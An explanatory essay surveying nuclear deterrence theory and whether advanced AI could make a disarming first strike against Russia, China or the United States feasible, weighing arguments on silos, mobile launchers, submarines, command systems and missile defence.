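# Mutual deterrence among states armed with advanced AI

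## What makes deterrence between nuclear states stable?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gained. The practice is ancient, but much of the modern theory dates from the late 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union were then acquiring the means to destroy each other's cities, and a small group of strategists, several at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, tried to work out whether this made war less likely. They concluded that the answer depended much less on whether the two sides had nuclear weapons than on whether either could hope to destroy the other's before launch. Some researchers now ask whether similar reasoning could keep the peace among states that build very advanced AI.

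Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans. An instruction-following AGI is built to do what its authorised operators tell it, so it would carry out an order to attack as faithfully as an order to defend. A rival state therefore has to judge the intentions of the people who give the orders.

### The power to strike back

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally so that an invader can expect to lose. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded, such as economic sanctions against an invader. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment, because neither superpower found a defence that could make a large nuclear attack fail.

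The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterward. A disarming first strike aims to destroy or disable so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate to serious effect. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. When two nuclear states both have this capability, neither gains by attacking, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought the arrangement irrational, coined the phrase in 1962 with the acronym in mind.

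In the 1950s many politicians and commentators assumed that MAD, or something like it, followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. Wohlstetter (1958) disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for RAND. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote, and he thought this was much harder than it looked. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed and in the strongest shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by that many missiles.

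Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order once its leaders decide to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force must meet all six to deter, and weapons that do well on one often do badly on another. Missile submarines were hard to find and so likely to survive, but an attacker might jam their communications or destroy the command centres that would send the order. A state also could not simply buy more targets than its enemy could hit, because by Wohlstetter's figures a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million.

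Wohlstetter wrote that if two sides could each destroy the other's retaliatory forces by firing first, they would be like two gunfighters in a Western. Each would run an extraordinary risk by waiting, even if their arsenals were exactly equal. First-strike stability is the opposite condition, in which no side does better by attacking first, even in a crisis.

### How much suspicion starts a war

Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 50 if it strikes first (because the rival's surviving weapons do some damage), and 100 if the rival strikes first. If the rival will attack with probability *p*, the state's expected loss is 100 × *p* if it waits and 50 if it strikes. Striking therefore gives the smaller expected loss once *p* exceeds 50%. If the rival's weapons become easier to destroy, so that the state loses only 10 by striking first, the threshold falls to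 10%. As a first strike becomes more disarming, less suspicion is needed to justify it, even if the state has not become more aggressive and the rival has done nothing hostile.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Written in terms of costs, his formula is:

threshold = (cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of suffering a first strike − cost of peace)

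The table applies it to the two cases above and to three others, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Peace | Striking first | Suffering a first strike | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Rival's force is easy to destroy | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| State expects to lose ground in peacetime | 30 | 50 | 100 | 29% |
| Rival adds powerful but exposed missiles | 0 | 52 | 200 | 26% |
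| Rival's force would survive any attack | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The row in which peace itself brings a loss shows the difference between two motives for war. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because an enemy attack seems imminent, so the motive depends on *p*. It makes a preventive attack because the balance of power will be worse later, so the motive depends on how bad continued peace looks. The motives add up, so a state that expects to decline needs less evidence of an imminent attack before it strikes. If the loss from peace exceeded 50 in the example, the state would do better by attacking even if it were certain that the rival would not attack. Wohlstetter had such cases in mind when he called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". Defeat in a peripheral war, or a revolt spreading through the satellite states towards Russia, might make a surprise attack the smaller risk for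 Soviet leaders.

Ellsberg used the point about exposed missiles to criticize a policy of the day. The United States was placing medium-range missiles in Europe that were slow to launch and sat at fixed sites without strong shelters. A Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, so they did little to make striking first more dangerous for the Soviet Union. But they could have done the Soviet Union great harm if the United States fired first, so they made waiting much more dangerous. The missiles therefore lowered the Soviet threshold for striking first, even though they looked like a stronger deterrent. Ellsberg preferred submarines and hardened or mobile missiles, which would raise that threshold.

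The formula is limited because it treats a government as a single rational decision-maker and relies on one side's guesses about the other side's preferences. Ellsberg acknowledged that these guesses could be badly wrong, that circumstances could change quickly, and that an attack could come from impulse or from a subordinate acting without authority. He therefore wanted waiting to be better than striking by a wide margin, so that errors and shocks would not make striking the better choice.

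### Why vulnerability can stabilise

Some defensive measures are dangerous because they make a first strike less risky. Interceptors that can stop 100 warheads are nearly useless against a surprise attack with 2,000. But if the state that owns them strikes first and leaves its rival with 100 warheads, they might stop the entire retaliation. Because such defenses are most useful to the side that attacks first, a rival that sees them being built has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire early.

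This reasoning lay behind the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) between the United States and the Soviet Union. In its preamble, the two governments declared that limiting missile defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. The treaty, which entered into force on 3 October 1972, allowed each side two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so in effect both governments agreed to leave most of their own people exposed. The United States withdrew in 2002, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

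The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of stable deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He compared the balance of terror to the custom of exchanging hostages, with each side's population serving as a pledge of its good behaviour. In his view, protecting the weapons is more urgent than protecting the people. A weapon that can kill civilians but cannot damage the other side's striking force gives its owner no reason to shoot first, and Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive". He even suggested that Americans should hope the problem of detecting submarines had no solution, although their own navy was working on it. Current worries about AI and nuclear forces begin with the possibility that this problem can be solved.

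Defence can strengthen deterrence if it protects the forces needed to retaliate. Schelling thought that an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a poor prospect, but that one that saved a large part of the bomber force might be enough to deter the attack altogether. He also argued, contrary to ordinary ideas about disarmament, that larger forces on both sides make cheating harder and a disarming strike less likely to work. If each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the victim's missiles, and the victim needs about 100 survivors to retaliate, the attacker needs about 200 missiles against a force of 200, about 800 against 400, and about 2,400 against 800. Schelling warned that the model was too simple to be much of an argument for arms races. It also assumes one warhead per missile. Missiles with several warheads, which came later, weaken the result because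 one of them can threaten several targets.

A serious objection to leaving people exposed is that deterrence may fail anyway. Wohlstetter strongly supported a protected second-strike force, but he also wanted some defence of cities because a war might begin by accident. He estimated that in a badly coordinated attack, defences might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. The ABM Treaty in effect accepted a higher death toll if war came in exchange for a lower risk of war. That judgement is defensible, though nobody has a reliable estimate of either the risk or the toll.

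### Fear of the other side's fear

So far *p* has been a given, but in practice each side's estimate depends partly on what it thinks the other side expects. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small suspicions could feed on one another until they caused a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

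Schelling's first attempt to model the story mathematically did not produce the spiral. In his model, each side gains 1 if neither attacks, gains *h* if it successfully surprises the other, loses *h* if the other surprises it, and gets 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking without good reason, through madness or mistake. If *h* is 0.5 and each side's chance is 20%, neither chooses to attack. If one side's chance is 80% instead, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too. There is no gradual build-up between the two outcomes. The tipping point is a chance of 1 − *h*, so it falls from 50% to 10% when *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The payoffs differ from those in the earlier example, but the lesson about disarming strikes is the same.

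This result is more reassuring than the lesson people usually draw from the burglar story. Two well-informed, rational governments do not go to war just because each worries about what the other is thinking. If the original danger is below the threshold, both can see that it is, so their fears about each other's fears have no basis.

The spiral returns when decisions depend on nerves or imperfect warning. A warning system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one, and on a given budget a state can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A state that grows more worried sets its system to react sooner. This makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, which gives its rival reason to react sooner too. Both end up quicker to react than they would choose to be under a binding agreement. Such an agreement is hard to enforce because neither state can inspect how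 long the other will wait to be sure. Schelling suggested that the richer side might sensibly pay to improve its opponent's warning system.

Wohlstetter saw the same conflict in day-to-day operations. Keeping forces alert, dispersed and mobile makes a deliberate attack less attractive but an accidental war somewhat more likely. The US Air Force reduced this risk for bombers by having them turn back unless they received an order to continue, but no one could reliably recall a missile. In 1958 he cited that year's accidents with B-47 bombers at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina. Historians still dispute how much of the peace between nuclear powers is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

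### Seven conditions

The Cold War writers were concerned with one act, an all-out nuclear attack. To apply their ideas elsewhere it helps to have a general statement of what deterrence needs. David Abecassis drew one up, partly from the work of the political scientist Michael Mazarr, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote it to test mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. His list turns on the idea of a red line, an act that a state says, or lets it be understood, will bring a response. Deterrence should succeed if:

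1. the opponent cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
4. its capability to carry out the threat is credible;
5. its will to do so is credible;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the opponent stands to gain;
7. the opponent is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

The essay illustrates the terms with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threatened consequences include military intervention and economic damage. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about how it would respond, which shows that a state can communicate its threats more or less clearly.

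An all-out nuclear attack meets the conditions about red lines almost automatically. Launching the missiles is itself the act that crosses the line, radar can detect a large launch, and every government already understands where the line is. Wohlstetter focused on the capability to retaliate, but he also doubted that retaliation would always do enough harm to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered, so a weak retaliation might not deter leaders who thought waiting was more dangerous.

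Deterrence also depends on a state's will to carry out its threats, which can be hard for others to believe. Retaliation does not bring back a country's destroyed cities, and starting a nuclear war on an ally's behalf invites one's own destruction. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would choose a catastrophe, but it can enter a confrontation that might escalate beyond its control. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery as two people roped together move down it. Sending troops into a limited war can deter in this way even if they have little prospect of winning, because their presence creates some risk of a general war. The method works only if the risk is real, so it relies on the same chance of accidents and misjudgements that first-strike stability is supposed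 to keep low.

Responsiveness requires an opponent to weigh consequences, but not to be perfectly rational, and Schelling remarked that threats often cannot control madmen or small children. He also noted that a threat of destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise to spare an opponent who complies, a requirement that the seven conditions do not list separately. A state may stop believing this promise if its rival looks too capable of a disarming first strike, and a state that expects an attack whatever it does has nothing to gain from restraint.

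## Could AI make a disarming nuclear first strike possible?

A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to deal with several kinds of weapons at once. The United States has nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as nuclear bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks, which can leave their garrisons and hide. Governments keep such a mix because an attack that works against one kind of weapon usually does little against the others. The attacker can destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the victim still launches, and a serious plan would probably need all three. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, counterforce.

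AI could contribute to such a plan at very different levels of ability. Today's AI can sift sensor data and find flaws in software. AGI might make military research and production so cheap that one state could build satellites and interceptors in numbers nobody can afford now. A superintelligence might find methods that no one has thought of. Researchers have studied the uses of today's AI in some detail, but the argument about AGI rests on a few rough cost estimates, and the argument about superintelligence is almost entirely conjecture.

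### How complete the strike has to be

If the victim has 200 launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability *k*, independently of the others, an average of 200 × (1 − *k*) survive. The chance that none survives is *k*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most five survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 6% |
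| 99% | 2 | 13% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | over 99.9% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher is almost certain to leave some able to retaliate. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. The last column matters to strategists who think a government might tolerate a handful of surviving launchers.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', and an error in that assumption could help or hurt the attacker. If the attacker also has a 30% chance of cutting every command link at once, so that no launcher receives the order to fire, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.004% to about 30%, even with the same 95% chance of destroying each launcher. But if the attacker believes it can destroy each launcher with 99.9% probability, and there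 is a 10% chance that its plan has an unnoticed flaw that lets half the launchers survive, such as tracking software that mistakes a certain decoy for a launcher, the average number of survivors rises from 0.2 to about 10. The attacker would have trouble estimating the size of either effect beforehand, and practice against single launchers would not reveal it.

### Silos

Missile silos have fixed, known locations, so their survival depends on withstanding a nearby nuclear blast. An attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one.

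The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this protection was disappearing. Their article is the best-known statement of the view that technology is making nuclear forces vulnerable again. In a summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they put the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. The chance rose because submarines could determine their own position more accurately and missiles had better guidance.

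If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target silo and misses are independent, an attack on 200 silos would leave an average of about 20 intact with one warhead per silo, about 2 with two, and about 0.2 with three. At the 1985 figure, the attacker would have needed about 49 warheads per silo, or nearly 10,000 in total, to match what two per silo could achieve in 2017.

The 90% figure comes from unclassified models, since nobody has ever attacked a field of silos. Modern AI also contributes little to it, because AI helps less against targets whose locations are already known. Lieber and Press were more cautious than their title might suggest. They thought the most powerful countries could still protect their forces, while weaker countries with small arsenals would struggle to.

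A government can also save its silo missiles by firing them before the attack arrives. A land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a government with warning satellites and radars may decide to fire as soon as it detects the launch. This policy, called launch on warning, risks a launch in response to a false alarm, but it means that accuracy alone cannot disarm a rival, so an attacker would also want faster weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has made the most detailed recent case that AI could make a disarming strike feasible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in only ten minutes. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*,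 estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. If both numbers are right, a government could not rely on warning to save silos within reach of such missiles.

### Mobile launchers

A truck-mounted missile is easy to destroy once found, so it survives by moving between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets, often at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press thought that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data links had since made such missiles much harder to hide.

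AI is well suited to finding missile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were sceptical of AI-enabled disarming strikes in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but even they accept that AI could help find launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. A state could train software on such pictures to recognise launchers, which would greatly reduce the area it needs to search.

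The speed of the analysis matters because a launcher keeps moving after the satellite has seen it. If it drives at 50 kilometres an hour and the last sighting is half an hour old, it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If the sighting is five minutes old, the circle covers about 55 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Real launchers keep mostly to roads, which makes both areas smaller. But the launcher can also move while the attacking missile is in flight. Even if the attacker knew its exact position at launch, during a ten-minute flight it could move anywhere within a circle of about 220 square kilometres. The attacker must then either correct the missile's aim in flight or cover the area with several nuclear warheads. Unclassified studies mostly assume that it would use several warheads, and its supply of them is limited.

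Mobile launchers are much easier to target in peacetime. According to Pimpale, Russia and China normally keep them in garrison, at fixed locations, so he thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. This weakens the sceptics' argument about hidden launchers, but it also narrows the circumstances in which a strike could work. The launchers will probably have dispersed by the time a state in a crisis considers pre-empting, so a peacetime strike is suited only to preventive attack.

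### Missile submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater is almost opaque to radar and other electromagnetic waves, so navies depend mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound and adds noise. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. An attacker that misses even one may suffer very heavy retaliation, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

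*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes how the three largest nuclear powers protect their missile submarines in different ways. American submarines disperse over tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, which makes even the first step of a search impractical. Russia and China have noisier submarines, and their ports lie close to American allies. They keep their submarines in home waters called bastions and defend them with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. American attack submarines are the main threat to these bastions, but the United States had only 50 in service in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

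AI could combine sonar, magnetic and satellite signals that are each too faint to mean much alone. Stefanick argues that signal processing has basic limits, because a more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 40 million square kilometres of ocean, which the searcher divides into 400,000 squares. If the detector finds a submarine 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in one empty square out of a thousand, it will report about 410 contacts, of which 400 are false. Repeated searches would rule out many of the false contacts, but the submarines would be moving in the meantime, and their owner could add decoys.

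In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could improve submarine detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considered it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. The sensors therefore help Russia and China guard their bastions before they help anyone search distant waters.

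Some researchers, however, think submarines may become easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, warned that new detection technologies might make it impossible to hide submarines by the 2050s. Graham and Singer report that China is building a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, intended to leave American and allied submarines nowhere to hide in the western Pacific. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. He would add satellites that measure depth with light, which could find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Since both methods would detect submarines only intermittently, underwater drones would have to follow each one after it was found.

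Sanchez's verdict on space-based sensors contradicts Pimpale's hopes for them. Sanchez is the better guide to what such sensors can do now and in the near future, because he assessed the technologies in a peer-reviewed journal, while Pimpale relies on a system that nobody has built. The Cold War gives some reason for caution, though, because submarines were vulnerable then, at least for a time, even without AI. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy accepts that the American navy was better at this than people usually think, but says it never came close to making a disarming strike possible. The navy benefited from noisy Soviet boats and from the narrow passages that those boats had to cross to reach the open ocean, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

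### Command and communications

A government cannot retaliate if it does not know that it is under attack, or if its orders do not reach its forces. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and radio links. Attacking this system is the main way an attacker could disable many launchers at once, in which case the earlier arithmetic would no longer apply. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) argued that threats to such systems were growing around the world and linked them to instability in crises.

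AI would do little against some of these parts. Command bunkers can lie 700 metres underground, so they are hard to reach even though an attacker may already know where they are. AI is more promising for tracking mobile command posts on land. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattack as both the most plausible method of attack and the hardest to assess. A successful cyberattack might disrupt orders or blind warning satellites, and even a short delay could give the attacker time to destroy the launchers.

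AI systems have become much better at finding software flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but still thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects that a cyberattack could cause confusion or delay, or make leaders doubt what their sensors report. An attacker also needs access to the network, and some command systems have no outside connection. The victim may discover access that lasts for months, and could reasonably take it as preparation for nuclear war. The attacker cannot test its malware on the real target, so it has to practise on a replica of the network. The accuracy of that replica depends on the attacker's intelligence about one of its rival's most secret systems.

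Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the national leadership. These arrangements make striking command links less useful, but they also increase the risk of an unauthorised or accidental launch.

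### Missile defence and Golden Dome

If some launchers survive, the attacker's last defense is to intercept their missiles. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, and Pimpale puts the chance that one hits its target at 55%. Four interceptors aimed at the same warhead would have a 96% chance of stopping it, and 44 would be enough for 11 warheads. If ten warheads arrived without decoys, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66%.

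That calculation understates how hard the defence's task would be. Missiles can carry light decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors and look like warheads to a sensor. Ten surviving launchers may also carry far more than ten warheads. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. According to the same article, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without demonstrating a system that can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

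AI could help with parts of missile defense. It could predict a missile's path more quickly, combine data from several sensors to tell warheads from decoys, and help design lighter interceptors. But software that identifies decoys needs realistic examples of the enemy's decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that the enemy has good reason to hide them. The enemy could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

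Under the current American programme, Golden Dome, President Trump ordered a shield in January 2025 against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports a far more modest first stage, in which the Pentagon plans to connect and upgrade mostly existing systems by 2028. These would protect against a limited attack by a state such as North Korea and against a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders before they can order a response. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons.

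The interceptors that could do most to weaken a rival's retaliation would be based in space. Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes them as a vast constellation of weapons that does not yet exist. In April 2026 the US Space Force gave 12 companies contracts for prototypes. The Pentagon has since dropped several firms from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the work on control software, according to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă…*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

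Golden Dome may prove too expensive to build. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and that the space interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion. Guetlein has said that he will not pursue the interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported his warning in August 2026 that the whole programme would probably end without more funding.

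The first stage of Golden Dome would add little to an American first strike. If it protects leaders and their ability to give orders, it may strengthen deterrence, for the same reason Schelling favoured defending bombers rather than cities. A large fleet of space interceptors would be more threatening, and Russia and China cannot be sure the programme will stop at the first stage.

### If AGI speeds up weapons research

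Most of the obstacles so far are as much about scale and cost as about physics. Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could remove them by the mid-2030s. His argument assumes AI that can do most engineering and office work, and a state that leads its rivals by a wide margin, but it does not require superintelligence.

Pimpale explains the effect through the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defence cannot win. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, the defence gains the advantage. Pimpale thinks a leading state could then afford satellites to track launchers and submarines, along with about 100,000 interceptors in space. He estimates that this would take two to five years from the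 time the state's AI lead became large enough.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that such savings are possible. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Both categories consist largely of mental work. The remaining 31% to 51% is spent on producing what they sell, including materials and manual labour.

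These figures support a smaller saving than the argument needs. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still pay for production, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%, and in Pimpale's example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. He replies that the price of parts also covers a great deal of mental work. A star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point, and mass production would spread design costs over many more units. Still, two small launch companies and one component are weak evidence for a hundredfold saving on weapons.

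The need for experiments also limits how quickly AI could develop weapons. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run tests and report the results. If physical tests take up 20% of a development programme and AI does everything else instantly, the programme would still take a fifth as long as before. Interceptors and undersea drones need extensive testing, and launching 100,000 objects into orbit would take time. Rivals would notice and could respond, perhaps by building more missiles or trying to slow the leader's AI programme. Pimpale believes that the leader could still improve its weapons faster than a rival could adapt.

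This is the most serious argument that a disarming strike is feasible, because it relies mainly on known technologies and gives reasons to think they could become affordable. It depends on a large lead that lasts for years. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months and was unsure which country would be ahead in the 2030s. He expects the leader's advantage to grow once AI contributes to its own development, but a rival that stayed within about a year of the leader could probably make many of the same savings.

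### Superintelligence

A superintelligence might not need to build any of these systems in their present form. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, lists several "superweapons" that might undermine mutual assured destruction. They include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that removes an adversary's ability to strike back. The paper also lists AI-generated deceptions that would confuse a rival about the attacker's intentions, and "unknown unknowns". It compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

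The paper lists these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely each one is or how long it would take to build. The entry for unknown unknowns is difficult to argue for or against. It would be rash to claim that AI vastly better than humans could never find a way to disarm a nuclear state, but seawater would still block a superintelligence's radar, and its missiles would still take minutes to arrive.

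*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, collects reasons to think that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker might, for example, send swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launch mechanisms. Delaney thinks such methods would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire, but this is a judgement made without a model of the attack. He doesn't treat it as decisive, and he sees about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence.

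Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than most sceptics. He suggests that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. He has also argued that AI could help the defender deceive the attacker's sensors, which would offset some of the gains in surveillance. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist on computation. For him, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Very rapid progress could leave an old force vulnerable until its owner repaired it. But armed forces are usually slow to absorb new technology, and such rapid progress would also give the attacker very little time to build, test and rehearse.

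### Whether a government would trust the plan

A technically possible strike still requires a leader willing to order it. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test the claim. The system might perform perfectly in exercises against American submarines and decoys and still fail against a Chinese deception that its makers had not foreseen. This is the shared flaw from the launcher example, and making the AI more capable does not remove it if people cannot check its reasoning.

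The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but held back from using them to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and reluctance to start another war. Pimpale thinks better accuracy could weaken this restraint, because an attacker could use smaller warheads with little fallout. He suggests that the death toll might fall from millions to tens of thousands. His estimate covers only the attack itself, so the total could be much higher if the victim managed to retaliate against cities.

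Strategists have also long disagreed about how much retaliation is too much. Many academic strategists think the exact fraction of an arsenal destroyed hardly matters unless it is practically everything, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the table of launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, but a 98% chance of leaving five or fewer. A government that would accept five surviving launchers therefore has a much easier technical problem than one that would accept none, and a lower threshold, in Ellsberg's sense, for striking first.

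On the published evidence, today's AI does not make a disarming strike against Russia, China or the United States possible. This judgement is firmer for submarines than for mobile launchers, and weaker for small arsenals that depend on a few hiding places. Lonergan (2025) complains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* of a great deal of hype, especially within the AI sector, about how military AI will affect deterrence, and the complaint seems fair for present systems. With AGI, the answer depends on how large a lead one state gains, how long that lead lasts, and whether weapons become as cheap as Pimpale expects.

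Rivals may not be able to tell how far such a programme has advanced. They could see thousands of interceptors going into orbit or sensors spreading across the seabed. But if a state became much better at analysing the pictures and signals it already collected, nothing visible would change, and its rivals would have to guess whether their launchers were still hidden.

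## How would nuclear states react if their forces seemed vulnerable?

A government must decide how to protect its launchers even if it cannot tell whether they are still hidden. Every number in Ellsberg's formula is an official's estimate, so a state can become more ready to fire even if its rival has gained no real power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fear of a disarming strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

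Officials have reason to act early, especially since new weapons take years to build. Overestimating a rival's AI wastes money on unneeded submarines, but a government that underestimates it could lose its deterrent without noticing. Russia, for example, is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles to get around American missile defences, even though no existing American system could stop a large Russian attack, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals because of gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

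The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He may well be right, but some countermeasures are much more likely than others to cause a war by mistake.

### Building and hiding more weapons

The simplest response is to build more launchers. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, two launchers would survive on average from a force of 200, and ten from a force of 1,000. Building more would give leaders no new reason to decide quickly, so the main added risk of accident comes from having more weapons to guard and maintain. But extra launchers would not help if the attacker cut the command links to all of them.

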